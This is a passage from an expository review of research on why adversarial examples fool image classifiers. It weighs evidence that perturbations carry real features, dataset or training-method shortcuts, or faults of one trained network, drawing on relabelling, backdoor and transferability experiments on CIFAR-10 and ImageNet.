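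Every result is well above guessing, so the basic finding holds, but the size of the effect varies widely. With fixed targets on CIFAR-10, the highest accuracy is twice the lowest, which suggests that accuracy depends heavily on the details of the attack and the training.

Ilyas and colleagues also checked which rule the new network had learned from fixed targets. They rescored it, counting an answer as correct if it was the next class on the list, which is the answer a network that had learned from visible content would give. It scored 16.2% this way, against 43.7% for the true labels, so it had relied more on the faint patterns than on the visible content, though not exclusively.

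They then rebuilt the fixed-target set by attacking an adversarially trained network, whose predictions seldom change under such small perturbations. A network trained on these images got only 5.8% of the true labels right but 65.5% of the shifted ones, so it had learned mostly from visible content. This is a useful control because the procedure and the labels were the same and only the content of the perturbations differed.

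Engstrom and colleagues claim less than some researchers, who regard these results as settling the matter in favour of features. They allow for other causes of adversarial examples, and they do not attribute the examples to the dataset alone, because perhaps only some network designs can learn the features in question.

### What a useful, non-robust feature could be

None of this reveals what the faint patterns are. Goh (2019), in *Two Examples of Useful, Non-Robust Features*, looked for them in the simplest possible setting, weighted sums of pixel values that separate trucks from frogs in CIFAR-10. If $a$ is the list of weights, the feature's usefulness under attack is

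$$\mathbb{E}\Big[\inf_{\lVert\delta\rVert\le\varepsilon} y f(x+\delta)\Big] = \mathbb{E}\big[y f(x)\big] - \varepsilon\,\frac{\lVert a\rVert}{\lVert a\rVert_\Sigma}$$

The first term on the right is the feature's ordinary usefulness. In the second, $\lVert a\rVert$ is the length of the weight vector and $\lVert a\rVert_\Sigma$ is how much the weighted sum varies across real images. A feature is fragile if real images hardly differ along its direction, because even a small change to an image is then large compared with that natural variation.

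Goh first examined the data's main directions of variation and found none that was both useful and non-robust. The fine-grained ones were non-robust but predicted little. However, he found two ways to construct a feature that was both.

A network could obtain a strong signal by adding up many fragile features that are each almost useless and that no person would notice. Suppose that 100 uncorrelated features each have a standard deviation of 1 and a usefulness of 0.05. Their sum has a standard deviation of 10, and its product with the label averages 5, so rescaling the sum to a standard deviation of 1 gives it a usefulness of 0.5. If the features are equally fragile and point in perpendicular directions, the rescaled sum is no more fragile than each feature alone.

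He could also combine a robust, useful feature with a fragile, useless one. The combination predicts the label because of its robust part, and an attacker can reverse it by changing its useless part. It meets the formal definition of a useful, non-robust feature, even though the part the attacker changes is unrelated to the class. The same could be true of a route. If a channel for monkey faces also responds to some meaningless speckle, an attack can activate it with speckle alone, and the altered panda will share a channel with real monkeys without gaining any of a monkey's features.

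Engstrom and colleagues reply that the fixed-target experiment rules out such mixtures as a full explanation. If attacks changed only the useless part of each mixture, the robust part would still indicate the original class. The new network would then learn to associate the robust part with the wrong label and fail on real images. It did not fail, so at least some of what attacks add must be predictive in itself. But this conclusion applies to perturbations as a whole, and any particular shared channel could still be such a mixture.

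### Small parts of meaningful patterns

Springer and colleagues asked whether these faint, non-robust features are separate from the features people use. A non-robust feature might respond to an artefact of the dataset unrelated to the animal, or to a small part of a meaningful pattern, such as the texture of the nose in the larger pattern of a whole dog. They call the second case entanglement.

To test for it, they took the networks trained on relabelled images, which should rely on non-robust features, and built test images in which only robust features should be informative. They started with a randomly chosen picture and altered it until an adversarially trained network's last-layer activations matched those for a different picture, say of a dog. They then labelled the altered picture "dog". Since the starting picture was random, anything left of it was unrelated to the label. If non-robust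 features were separate artefacts, these test images should not contain them, and the networks should do no better than chance.

The networks trained with random targets scored 21% to 23% on the CIFAR-10 versions of these images, where chance is 10%, and 24% to 31% on the nine ImageNet classes, where chance is about 11%. Leaked robust features could explain some of the accuracy above chance. With fixed targets, leakage can't help, and robust features should push accuracy below chance, but the networks still scored 11% to 14% on CIFAR-10 and 22% to 24% on ImageNet.

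This is fair evidence of entanglement on ImageNet but weak on CIFAR-10, where the margin is one to four points. The design also assumes that the test images contain no separate non-robust patterns. Crawford and colleagues found that networks trained on images built this way come to rely on non-robust features again. They take this as a sign that robust features consist partly of non-robust ones, which would support entanglement, but it could also mean that the images still contain separate non-robust patterns. Springer and colleagues conclude only that "at least some" non-robust features indicate the same patterns as robust ones.

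If they are right, part of what an attack adds is genuine in the sense used here, because a dog's nose predicts "dog" in any collection of photographs. An example would be the altered panda that Cao and colleagues traced, in which a faint eye seemed to complete a monkey's face.

### Does the new network merely copy the old one?

Wallace (2019), in *Learning from Incorrectly Labeled Data*, objected that the new network may do well because it copies the first one, a process called distillation. The first network determined which altered images count as "horse", so the labels contain information about that network. By fitting them, the new network could reconstruct the first, whatever the perturbations contain.

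Wallace supported this with an experiment that used no perturbations. He trained a ResNet-18 on CIFAR-10 for only two passes through the training data, reaching 63.1% test accuracy. He then had it label all 50,000 training images and kept only the 18,768 it got wrong. A new network trained on these unaltered images with the first network's wrong labels reached 49.7% test accuracy, more than Ilyas and colleagues obtained with fixed targets.

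In another experiment, he used a network trained on handwritten digits to label pictures of clothing, so that a dress might become an "8". A new network trained only on the clothing and these labels then recognised 91% of real digits. Finally, he gave random labels to 32 random points in a square and trained a small network to fit them. He then trained a new network on adversarial versions of the points with the wrong labels. The new network classified 23 of the 32 original points correctly, where guessing would average 16. Because the original labels were random, it can only have recovered the first network's arbitrary boundary.

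Engstrom and colleagues answer that such copying is what they had in mind. The experiment also works when the new network has a different design from the old one, so the new network cannot be reproducing the old one's weights and must be picking up the features that the old one used. If those features predicted nothing in unseen images, even a perfect copy would be useless on the test set. They seem to be right about this, and it limits what we can conclude from the 32 points, since Wallace tested on the same points that the first network had memorised. Engstrom and colleagues also cite *Adversarial Examples are Just Bugs, Too* (Nakkiran, 2019), which constructs attacks that fool the first network but from which a new one learns almost nothing. If labels that agree with the first network were enough for copying, a new network should have learned from those attacks too.

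The reply's explanation of Wallace's own result is more of a problem for its case. A half-trained network might associate green backgrounds with frogs and therefore label a horse on grass "frog". A new network trained on that mistake learns that green means "frog", which is right often enough to raise its test score. But a green background is a typical shortcut, like the grass in pictures of cows. The explanation therefore supports the claim that what passes from one network to the other is predictive within CIFAR-10, but does not show that it would be predictive anywhere else.

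Ilyas and colleagues ran one such check on CIFAR-10.1, a newer test set whose images differ somewhat from CIFAR-10's. The network trained with fixed targets scored 44%, about the same as before, and the one trained with random targets scored 55%, down from 63.3%. The faint patterns therefore remain predictive after a mild change of data, though CIFAR-10.1 was built to imitate CIFAR-10 and may repeat many of its peculiarities.

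*The Dimpled Manifold Model of Adversarial Examples in Machine Learning* (2021) gives a geometric explanation, without useful non-robust features, of how a network trained on mislabeled adversarial images can still classify real images correctly. Suppose that all real images lie on a flat sheet, with cats in one region and guacamole in another. The network's boundary passes ε below the cats and ε above the guacamole, and the network labels whatever lies above the boundary "cat". An attack pushes a cat down by 2ε, which changes its label to "guacamole". A new network trained on such images, with their new labels, needs a boundary above the displaced cats. If that boundary runs between them and the sheet, the real cats lie above it, and the new network labels them correctly. But height above the sheet is the same for all real images, so it is not a feature of the data in any useful sense.

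The explanation works only if the new network, for some reason, learns a boundary that follows the sheet. With fixed targets, a boundary that cut straight through the sheet between the two regions would fit the displaced images equally well but get every real image wrong. The accuracy figures alone can't rule out this explanation.

### What theory adds

Two mathematical studies ask what a perturbation contains. Kumano, Kera and Yamasaki (2024), in *Theoretical Understanding of Learning from Adversarial Perturbations*, consider a network with one hidden layer and two classes, labelled +1 and −1. They assume that the training images are almost perpendicular to one another, as lists of numbers, and that training continues indefinitely. The sign of a simple sum then determines the network's decision on a new image $z$:

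$$F(z) = \sum_n \lambda_n\, y_n \langle x_n, z\rangle, \qquad \lambda_n > 0$$

Each training image $x_n$ contributes $\lambda_n y_n \langle x_n, z\rangle$ to the classifier's score for $z$. This contribution favours the image's own label $y_n$ more strongly the more $x_n$ resembles $z$, as measured by the inner product. The quickest way to raise the score is to move $z$ along $\sum_n \lambda_n y_n x_n$. So a perturbation towards class +1 may look like noise, but it adds a faint copy of every training image in that class and subtracts a faint copy of every image in the other.

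A new network trained on the altered images, with target labels $t_n$ and positive weights $\lambda'_n$ of its own, decides by the sign of

$$\frac{\sum_n \lambda'_n\, t_n \langle x_n, z\rangle}{\sum_n \lambda'_n} \;+\; \varepsilon\,\frac{F(z)}{\left\lVert \sum_n \lambda_n y_n x_n \right\rVert}$$

The first term comes from the visible images with their wrong labels. The second comes from the perturbations and is the old network's own sum, multiplied by a positive number. With random targets, the contributions to the first term largely cancel. For a typical test image, the second term outgrows the first roughly in proportion to the square root of the number of training images, so with enough data the new network classifies the image as the old one does, unless the image closely resembles a few of the training images. Kumano and colleagues also show that the method can work when they add the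 perturbations to pure random noise. In that case, the new network can't have learned from something in the original photographs, such as a horse in the background of a frog picture.

Kumano, Kera and Yamasaki (2024), in *Wide Two-Layer Networks can Learn from Adversarial Perturbations*, drop the assumption about perpendicular images and allow any data distribution, but they need a very wide network whose weights hardly change during training. The perturbation is again a weighted sum of the training images, plus a bounded remainder. The old and new networks agree on an image if two simplified classifiers agree on it and it lies far enough from both of their boundaries. More pixels, larger perturbations and more training images make these conditions easier to meet.

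Both studies cover shallow networks with two classes, and their clearest results are for random targets. Reversed labels are the closest match to the fixed-target version, but the earlier paper's result for them also depends on assuming that ordinary classifiers concentrate on non-robust features, which is close to what the experiment was meant to show.

The theorems also support Wallace about as much as they support Ilyas and colleagues. They prove that the new network agrees with the old one, whether or not the old one is right. A perturbation that blends all the training pictures of cows will include both the cows and the grass behind them.

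### What this predicts about routes

Ilyas and colleagues measured only accuracy in the relabelling experiment. They did not record which channels the perturbations activated in the first network, or which ones the new network used to recognise real images, so the experiment's link to internal routes is an inference.

Another experiment in the same paper comes closer. Ilyas and colleagues altered a random picture until an ordinary network's last-layer activations matched those for a real image of a different class. The result still looked more like the starting picture, but they gave it the real image's label. A new network trained on such pictures classified 87.7% of unaltered CIFAR-10 test images correctly, and Crawford and colleagues obtained 81.5%. The pictures were built to share the end of the route with real images of the class they were labeled as, and what they share is enough to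 teach a new network most of the task. But the researchers forced a match across the whole last layer, whereas an ordinary attack only has to change the predicted label.

If the routes carry real features, the channels that an altered image shares with real target-class images should help to classify unaltered images. Zhang and colleagues' finding that weakening the most disturbed channels damages classification fits this, although they did not single out the channels shared with the target class. Lower layers should also activate the shared channels through much the same connections as they do for real images of the class, since the perturbation supposedly adds patterns that those images contain. But Qiu and colleagues found that altered images rely partly on connections foreign to the predicted class. A defender could answer that a monkey pattern added to a picture of a panda would naturally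 use unusual connections, but an attack that exploited a fault would use them too.

A direct test would combine the two lines of research. Researchers could attack images while keeping the perturbation from activating the channels shared with the target class, relabel the results, and train a new network on them. If those channels carry the useful patterns, this network should learn much less than one trained on ordinary attacks of the same size.

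## The case that the routes carry shortcuts of the dataset or the training task

Ilyas and colleagues judged the faint patterns in perturbations mainly by how well they predict the labels of CIFAR-10's own test images, and a shortcut can pass that test. Suppose that one camera took 90% of the cow pictures in a collection but only 10% of the others, and that it leaves a faint trace in its pictures. Let a feature $f$ equal +1 where the trace is present and −1 where it is absent, and $y$ equal +1 for cows and −1 for everything else. The average of $y \cdot f$ is then 0.9 − 0.1 = 0.8. If the collection is split at random into training and test images, the trace is correlated with cows in both sets, so the feature is just as useful on the test images, however many there are. In another collection, where that camera took half of the pictures of every kind, the average is zero.

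A network trained on the first collection would benefit from a channel that detects the trace. Real cow pictures would activate this channel, as would a panda picture once an attack had added the trace. A tracing method would correctly show that the altered panda shares a route with real cows, but the shared channel would be detecting the camera's trace. The tracing studies compared altered images with real images from the same dataset, so their results fit this account and the account based on real features equally well.

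Networks can learn shortcuts this faint, as unlearnable examples show. *Availability Attacks Create Shortcuts* (2021) reports that deep networks are also very vulnerable to synthetic patterns too faint to see, even though a linear classifier can sort these patterns by label.

### Moving the patterns to other training methods

*Adversarial Examples Are Not Real Features* (Li, Wang and colleagues, 2023) changes the training task instead of the dataset. Its argument starts from backdoors, which an attacker creates by adding a pattern, such as a small coloured patch, to some training images and giving them all one label. The trained network then gives that label to any image with the patch. The patch helps to predict labels in that dataset but is otherwise meaningless. The paper therefore counts a feature as truly useful only if it helps under several training methods.

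They built their datasets with the matching procedure of Ilyas and colleagues, which alters a random picture until its last-layer activations match those of a real image and then gives it that image's label. An ordinary network and a perturbation no longer than 0.5 produce a dataset of non-robust features. An adversarially trained network with no limit on the perturbation produces a dataset of robust features, and the pictures can come to look like their labelled class. The non-robust pictures matter most here because the procedure makes them share the end of the route with real images of their labelled class.

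Li and colleagues trained networks on each dataset with four methods:

- Supervised learning trains the network to predict the labels.
- Contrastive learning makes two randomly distorted versions of each picture and trains the network to give them similar activations, and to give other pictures different ones.
- Masked-image training hides patches of a picture and trains the network to fill them in.
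- Diffusion training adds noise to a picture and trains the network to remove it.

The last three use no labels. To test what these networks had learned, Li and colleagues trained a linear classifier on their activations, using the constructed dataset's labels, and tested it on ordinary images. They divided each accuracy by that of the same method trained on the original images, so a ratio of 1 means that training on the constructed images worked just as well. Tiny-ImageNet is a reduced version of ImageNet with 200 classes.

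| Images | Training method | Robust features | Non-robust features |
|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10 | Contrastive | 0.79 | 0.43 |
| CIFAR-10 | Lowest of the four | 0.79 | 0.31 |
| Tiny-ImageNet | Supervised | 0.88 | 0.65 |
| Tiny-ImageNet | Diffusion | 0.86 | 0.14 |
| Tiny-ImageNet | Contrastive | 0.78 | 0.07 |

They also extracted non-robust patterns from networks trained without labels, this time starting from random noise instead of a picture. A new contrastive network trained on patterns from another contrastive network correctly classified 60.0% of CIFAR-10 test images, where guessing gives 10%. The same patterns gave 18.7% with supervised training, 13.7% with diffusion training and 10.1% with masked-image training. Patterns from a diffusion network gave 31.1% with diffusion training and 14% to 18% with the other methods. The one exception was patterns from a masked-image network, which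 worked about as well for contrastive training (21.7%) as for masked-image training (22.2%).

Attacks likewise transferred well between supervised networks of different designs but poorly between networks trained by different methods, even when the design was the same. Li and colleagues conclude that non-robust features are shortcuts of one training method, much like a backdoor pattern, and not real features.

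### Spurious, or only ignored?

This conclusion goes further than the experiment supports. How strongly a pattern correlates with the label in CIFAR-10's test images doesn't depend on how a network is trained. If a network trained on the patterns with supervision classifies those images well, the patterns predict the label there, even if another method fails. That failure shows only that the other method didn't learn the patterns, or didn't learn them in a form that a linear classifier could use.

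The three methods without labels gain little from learning faint patterns. A contrastive network has to recognise two versions of the same picture, and the visible content is usually enough for that. Masked-image training penalises the squared error in each pixel. If pixel values have a standard deviation of about 0.25, the squared variation over the 3,072 numbers of a CIFAR-10 image adds up to about 190. A pattern of length 0.5 adds at most 0.25 to that total, or about one part in 770, so ignoring it barely increases the network's error. The visible content fits the label in the robust dataset, but in the non-robust dataset it comes from a random picture and is unrelated to the label. These methods would therefore do better on the robust dataset even if both kinds of feature were equally real. Similarly, a method that randomly changes the colours of its training pictures will learn little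 about colour, but that would not show that the yellow of lemons is spurious.

Something may still have carried over on CIFAR-10 despite the low ratios. A contrastive network in the same paper classified 78.5% of ordinary images correctly. If that is typical, a ratio of 0.43 corresponds to about 34% accuracy, more than three times the 10% expected from guessing.

The patterns from contrastive networks are the best evidence that faint patterns are closely tied to a training method. Supervised networks trained on pictures with these patterns reached only 18.7% accuracy, even though supervised training rewards any signal that predicts the label. The pictures also started from noise, so they had no visible content to compete with the patterns. But a contrastive network trained on the same pictures learned enough to classify 60% of real images correctly, so the pictures must contain information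 about the real classes. The supervised networks may have learned an easier rule that fit the constructed pictures but failed on real ones.

A further experiment suggests that some of the gap between methods comes from technical details. Perturbations computed from the contrastive objective reduced classification accuracy on CIFAR-10 from 78.5% to 70.3%, while perturbations computed from the labels reduced it to 0.8%. When Li and colleagues left out the random distortions and an extra set of layers that only contrastive training uses, accuracy fell to 59.8%. When they instead pushed the image's activations as far as possible from their original values, it fell to 33.2%. They accept that the distinction between training methods "is not absolute".

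Their results therefore support the claim that the faint patterns a network learns depend on how it was trained. They provide little evidence about dataset shortcuts, because every method was tested on images from the same source as its training images.

### Frequency shortcuts

Any image is a sum of wave patterns, with low frequencies carrying broad shading and high frequencies carrying fine texture. A frequency shortcut is a small set of frequencies that a network relies on to recognise one class. In *What do neural networks learn in image classification?*, Wang, Veldhuis and colleagues (2023) trained networks on artificial images in which one class had its own band of frequencies. The networks learned that class first, whether the band was high or low. The frequencies they used therefore depended on what set the classes apart in the data.

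They then searched for shortcuts in ImageNet-10, which has ten of ImageNet's classes. For each class, they removed one frequency at a time from its images and selected the 5% of frequencies whose removal raised the loss most. They then filtered images of all classes to keep only those frequencies. ResNet-18 still recognised 80% of the zebras, compared with 96% before filtering. It also labelled 12% of the filtered images from other classes "zebra", compared with 0.2% before. With the frequencies selected for container ships, it recognised 54% of the ships and gave that label to 19% of the other images. For VGG-16, these figures were 70% and 42%. Most classes did not show such heavy reliance on a few frequencies. For six of the ten, ResNet-18 recognised at most 14% of the filtered images.

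To test the networks outside the dataset, Wang and colleagues collected 700 paintings, cartoons, sculptures and other depictions of ten related classes, with horses replacing zebras and fishing vessels replacing container ships. ResNet-18's average accuracy fell from 92% to 37%. It classified only 2 of the 70 horses as zebras, and Wang and colleagues take this as a sign that it had learned stripes and neglected the animal's shape.

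This is weak evidence of a shortcut. Stripes distinguish zebras from horses in any collection of photographs, so they are a genuine feature in the sense used here, even though Wang and colleagues' network relied on them too much and labeled a person in zebra-print clothes "zebra". The fishing vessels are more instructive. ResNet-18 put 43% of them in the ship class, above its average, and Wang and colleagues attribute this to textures that the two kinds of ship share. If they are right, a network can do well on a new dataset because its shortcut is present there too.

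Wang and colleagues ran no attacks, but in *Hold me tight! Influence of discriminative features on deep network boundaries*, Ortiz-Jiménez, Moosavi-Dezfooli and colleagues (2020) measured the smallest perturbation in each frequency band that changes a network's answer. On CIFAR-10, perturbations of similar size worked in all bands. They then trained a new network on the training images with the high frequencies filtered out, and it became largely insensitive to perturbations in those bands. Its accuracy on the original test images was only about three points lower than the ordinary network's, but the ordinary network classified just 27.45% of the filtered images correctly.

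So ordinary training had made the network depend on fine detail that the task barely requires, and an attacker can exploit that dependence. A shortcut would produce this result, but so would a real feature that duplicates information elsewhere in the picture.

### Planting a shortcut

Nobody knows which patterns in a natural dataset predict the label only by accident, so a decisive test requires planting one. The planted pattern should predict the label only in the training data, where real features also predict it, and should be faint enough for an attacker to add within ε. Researchers can then check whether attacks add the pattern, and whether the altered images take the same route as images that contain it. A second network, trained without the pattern, serves as a control. Three studies each provide part of this test.

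Shah, Tamuly and colleagues (2020), in *The Pitfalls of Simplicity Bias in Neural Networks*, planted a large, visible shortcut by stacking a handwritten 0 on top of every picture of a car and a handwritten 1 on top of every picture of a truck. Several standard networks reached 100% accuracy using the digit alone. Randomly swapping the vehicles left their scores essentially unchanged, although a network trained only on the vehicles could tell them apart 95.4% of the time. The researchers also computed a universal perturbation, a single change that fools the network on many images. For one network, 99.3% of this perturbation fell on the digit's half of the picture.

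Shah and colleagues trained networks on other artificial data, in which one simple feature was right 95% of the time and several complex ones were always right. The networks used only the simple feature and scored about 95%. So a network can depend on a shortcut even when better predictors are available.

The evidence that comes closest to showing a route is from a defence. In *Gotta Catch 'Em All*, Shan, Wenger and colleagues (2019) trained networks to give a chosen label to any image containing a particular pattern. The simplest pattern was a 6 × 6 square of noise in one corner, blended in at 10% strength, which can change a pixel value by up to 25 levels. They took the pattern's signature to be the average of the activations it produced in the layer before the class scores. Six standard attacks aimed at the chosen label then produced images with activations close to this signature. A detector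 based on this similarity caught at least 93.8% of the attacks on four datasets while wrongly flagging 5% of ordinary images.

In a network trained without the pattern, attacked and ordinary images did not differ clearly in their similarity to the signature. The match also extended beyond the last layer. In a traffic-sign network, about 900 neurons picked at random from all but the first two layers were enough to detect more than 96% of attacks. The attacks had therefore found the planted shortcut and activated many of the neurons that it activates, although Shan and colleagues did not trace which of these neurons produced the label.

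The planted route was the easiest for attacks to follow, but not the only one. Nicholas Carlini, a security researcher, designed two attacks that avoided the signature and broke the basic version of the defence. Standard attacks also succeeded about as often on networks without the pattern, so a planted shortcut redirects attacks but isn't necessary for them to work.

In Shan's experiment, the attacker aimed at the planted class. Mu, Niu and colleagues (2022), in *Progressive Backdoor Erasing via connecting Backdoor and Adversarial Attacks*, allowed the attack to produce any wrong class. On ordinary CIFAR-10 networks, the altered images were spread evenly across the classes. On networks with a backdoor, at least 40% were classified as the backdoor's target class. The survey *Navigating Shortcuts, Spurious Correlations, and Confounders* (2024) treats backdoor triggers as a source of spurious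 correlations, so this experiment is a fair test of a planted shortcut.

Mu and colleagues also compared activations in the last convolutional layer. With a backdoor triggered by a slight warping of the image, the average distance between the activations of attacked images and those of images with the trigger was 15.9, compared with 48.1 when the attacked images came from a clean network. Some of this closeness is expected, because images that receive the same label tend to have similar activations near the output. The shift in which class untargeted attacks lead to is better evidence, because nothing in the attack favoured the planted class.

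Not every shortcut makes a network easier to attack. *Explicit Tradeoffs between Adversarial and Natural Distributional Robustness* (2022) reports that networks trained on CIFAR-10 images with a colour or lighting cue tied to their class resisted attacks better than usual, as long as the cue was present at test time. This is probably because a small perturbation can't reverse a strong colour cast. A shortcut can explain adversarial examples only if it is faint enough for such a perturbation to reverse.

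These experiments establish that attacks will use an easy shortcut if a dataset offers one, but not that CIFAR-10 or ImageNet contains such shortcuts. Attacks would also use a real feature that was equally easy. Ortiz-Jiménez and colleagues trained a network on artificial data with 100 dimensions, in which a single direction separated the two classes and the rest was noise. The median distance to the network's boundary was 2.5 along that direction and 12.4 when the search excluded it. The planted signal was the whole task here, and small perturbations worked best along it, as they did with the planted shortcuts. Within one dataset, real features and shortcuts are both just correlations with the label, so training can't teach a network to distinguish them.

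### The reply: predictive signals are real

Ilyas and colleagues treat any signal that predicts the labels of unseen images as a property of the data, even if people cannot recognise it. Ortiz-Jiménez and colleagues provide some support for this view. They swapped the high and low frequencies in ImageNet images, turning broad shapes into fine detail, and trained new networks on the result. The frequency bands in which small perturbations could change the networks' predictions largely swapped too. A network's sensitivity to a band therefore depends on the predictive information in that band, whether or not people can see it.

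Some of the disagreement is about words. *Scaling Adversarial Training to Large Perturbation Bounds* (2022) analyses a simple model with one strong feature, which matches the label about 90% of the time, and many weak ones, each slightly correlated with it. It calls the weak features spurious because changing them would not change the label a person gives. Under Ilyas and colleagues' definition, the same features are useful but non-robust. If "spurious" means only that people don't use a signal, the reply succeeds, because there is no reason for a network to use only the signals people notice.

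The reply works less well against the camera trace, which also predicts the labels of unseen images but fails in another collection. Answering that objection requires images from outside the dataset. The faint patterns remained predictive on CIFAR-10.1, which counts in favour of real features. But as the example of the fishing vessels suggests, a new test set can expose a shortcut only if it lacks that shortcut, and CIFAR-10.1 imitates CIFAR-10 so closely that it may well contain the same ones.

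## The case that many adversarial examples are errors of one trained network

Real features and shortcuts both predict labels within a dataset, so a perturbation that targets either one changes something predictive. An adversarial bug changes nothing predictive and instead exploits a fault in one network's weights, which a second network trained on the same images probably won't have. Nakkiran produced such examples on purpose, and Crawford and colleagues later estimated how often ordinary attacks produce them.

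### An attack that avoids useful features

Suppose an attack alters a picture of a dog until a network labels it "plane". Planes usually appear against blue sky, so the attack will probably make the picture slightly bluer, which would push most networks towards "plane". Nakkiran's attack discourages changes like this and favours changes that work on only one network.

It uses a network $f$ to attack, here a ResNet-18 trained on CIFAR-10, and ten more networks $f_i$ of the same design, trained from different random starting weights. The attack minimises

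$$L(f, x, y_{\text{target}}) + \frac{1}{10}\sum_{i=1}^{10} L(f_i, x, y)$$

where $y$ is the true class. The first term falls as $f$ gives "plane" a higher probability, and the second falls as the other ten give "dog" a higher probability. A bluer picture lowers the first term but raises the second, so the attack gains little from it. A change that affects only $f$ lowers the first term at no cost.

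Nakkiran then made a fixed-target training set from the results and trained a new network on it. These are the figures for ε = 8/255:

| | Ordinary attack | Changed loss |
|---|---|---|
| Fools the attacked network | 99.6% | 98.6% |
| Fools a newly trained network, with the same target class | 52.1% | 0.8% |
| New network trained on the relabelled images, scored on true labels | 23.7% | 2.5% |
| The same network, scored on the next class in the list | 40.4% | 75.9% |

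The network in the second row was not one of the ten, so the examples fail even on networks the attack had no access to. The 2.5% is below the 10% expected from guessing because the new network learned the visible content. The method isn't limited to CIFAR-10 or to one network design. *Generating Adversarial Examples with Controllable Non-Transferability* (Wang, Zhang and colleagues, 2020) reports similar attacks on ImageNet that fooled one design but not others known to the attacker.

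Results with fixed targets are inconclusive, because a new network might ignore faint but real features when the visible content offers an easier rule. Crawford and colleagues therefore also ran the experiment with random targets, which remove that rule. The new network reached 11.3% accuracy with random targets, barely better than guessing, and 7.8% with fixed targets.

*The Space of Transferable Adversarial Examples* (2017) points out that networks that rely on different features need not share adversarial examples. An example that fails to transfer might therefore still use a real feature that only one network learned. The result for random targets is some evidence against this, because a new network with nothing else to learn from should have learned that feature too, unless it was very hard to learn.

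The perturbations may still contain some features, though. The second term of the loss also rewards adding patterns of the true class, such as making the dog look more typical of dogs. With fixed targets, those patterns would strengthen the misleading rule and could explain part of the very low accuracy. It is safer to conclude only that the perturbations contain almost no useful features of the target class.

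### Where such faults could come from

Nakkiran also built a dataset where no feature is fragile by any reasonable definition. Every image is all white or all black, with a little random noise in each pixel, and 10% of the labels are wrong. A simple linear classifier can separate the two classes even under perturbations nine times as large as the noise. Yet after a ResNet-18 had trained on 10,000 of these images and fitted 99.9% of their labels, perturbations one-tenth the size of the noise changed its prediction on almost every test image.

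After one pass through the training data, the network was still robust. To fit the wrong labels later, it had to use pixel noise to tell a mislabelled white image from other white images. Its output therefore had to change sharply over very short distances. Engstrom and colleagues note that without the wrong labels or the overfitting, ordinary networks trained on these images do not become vulnerable.

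Faults could also arise without wrong labels. *Adversarial Examples Exist in Two-Layer ReLU Networks for Low Dimensional Linear Subspaces* (2023) considers images that all lie in a flat subspace of the space of images, and proves that a small perturbation at right angles to that subspace can fool the network. The images in the data don't vary in that direction, so it can't help predict their labels. Starting with smaller weights or penalizing large ones reduces the fault. This suggests that the fault is partly left over from the random starting weights, which would explain why it differs between networks. However, the theorem covers only two-layer networks and data that lie in a flat subspace.

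Engstrom and colleagues reply that fixing such bugs would not eliminate adversarial examples, because those based on useful features would remain. They also regard Nakkiran's result as support for a link between transfer and features, since the examples that don't transfer are the ones a new network learns nothing from. Nakkiran agrees that ordinary attacks exploit features. The exchange left open how often they exploit bugs instead.

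### Scoring a perturbation by its effect on other networks

Crawford and colleagues answer this with a score. For each attacked network they train four more in the same way from different random starting weights, and average the four networks' class probabilities to get $\tilde f$. If $x$ is the original image, $x'$ the altered one, and $y$ and $y'$ the source and target classes, the score is

$$\frac{JS\big(\tilde f(x),\, \tilde f(x')\big)}{d_{y,y'}}$$

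The Jensen–Shannon distance, $JS$, measures how much two lists of probabilities $p$ and $q$ differ. With $m$ as their midpoint, it is

$$JS(p,q) = \sqrt{\tfrac{1}{2}\sum_c p_c \ln\frac{p_c}{m_c} + \tfrac{1}{2}\sum_c q_c \ln\frac{q_c}{m_c}}$$

The divisor $d_{y,y'}$ is the average distance between unaltered images of the two classes. Dividing by it corrects for networks with more extreme probabilities, which produce larger distances for every pair of images. A score near 1 means that the perturbation changed the four networks' outputs about as much as replacing the image with a real image of the target class would. A score near 0 means that the outputs hardly changed, and Crawford and colleagues count such an example as a bug.

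Suppose that there are only two classes, and that the four networks on average give a real cat 95% for "cat" and 5% for "dog", and a real dog the reverse. The usual distance between the classes is then 0.703. An attack makes a fifth network label a cat "dog", with one of these effects on the other four:

| Effect on the four networks | Average for "cat" | Distance | Score |
|---|---|---|---|
| All four become slightly less confident | 90% | 0.068 | 0.10 |
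| One is completely fooled | 72.5% | 0.225 | 0.32 |
| All four are completely fooled | 5% | 0.703 | 1.00 |

To score below 0.05, an example would have to keep the average for "cat" above about 92.6%. That cutoff is strict enough that an example can miss it without fooling any of the four.

### How the mixture changes with ε

Crawford and colleagues attacked a ResNet-50 on CIFAR-10 with 100 steps of projected gradient descent towards a chosen class and scored only the attacks that changed the label.

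| | ε = 1/255 | ε = 3/255 | ε = 5/255 | ε = 8/255 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Images still classified correctly | 66.5% | 3.7% | 0.7% | 0.7% |
| Successful attacks scoring below 0.01 | 23.1% | 14.3% | 0.3% | 0.0% |
| Successful attacks scoring below 0.05 | 51.4% | 32.3% | 10.4% | 0.1% |
| Successful attacks scoring below 0.10 | 64.3% | 39.6% | 14.5% | 0.2% |

The share of successful attacks that barely affect the other networks falls from about half at 1/255 to almost none at 8/255. A smaller network trained on photographs of house numbers showed the same trend, with the share below 0.05 falling from 22.3% at 3/255 to 0.6% at 8/255.

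These are shares of successful attacks, and at 1/255 most attacks fail. The network classified 94.1% of unaltered images correctly, and the attack changed its answer on roughly 28% of the test images. About half of those changes count as bugs, or about 14% of all test images. The same calculation gives about 29% at 3/255 and 10% at 5/255. Bugs are therefore most common at 3/255, even though they make up a smaller share of successful attacks there than at 1/255.

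Every perturbation permitted at 1/255 is also permitted at 8/255, so a larger ε doesn't remove any bugs. At 8/255, an ordinary attack hardly ever ends in a non-transferring example, but Nakkiran's attack found them for nearly every image. The percentages therefore describe which examples an attack selects, not how many bugs the network has. Crawford and colleagues suggest that gradients favour predictive features because those features had the most influence on the loss during training. Bugs often need a smaller perturbation, so they dominate only while ε is too small for the attack to change the features enough.

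The score may overstate the share of bugs at small ε. If an image lies close to the attacked network's boundary, a trace of a real feature could change its label but hardly change the outputs of four networks whose boundaries lie slightly farther away. That example would get a low score despite using a real feature. Crawford and colleagues acknowledge that the two kinds of example probably form a continuum. They add that the score relies on identically trained networks arriving at similar boundaries, which won't happen for every dataset and design.

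The mixture also depends on the network. At ε = 8/255, 26.1% of successful attacks on an adversarially trained ResNet-50 scored below 0.05, compared with 0.1% for the ordinary network. Far fewer attacks on the adversarially trained network succeeded, but comparing the two networks at the same ε would still mean comparing different mixtures.

### Random changes to the altered image

During training, Crawford and colleagues randomly flipped, cropped, slightly rotated and recoloured the images, which encourages a network to rely on features that survive such changes. If a perturbation works by adding one of those features, it should also survive those changes.

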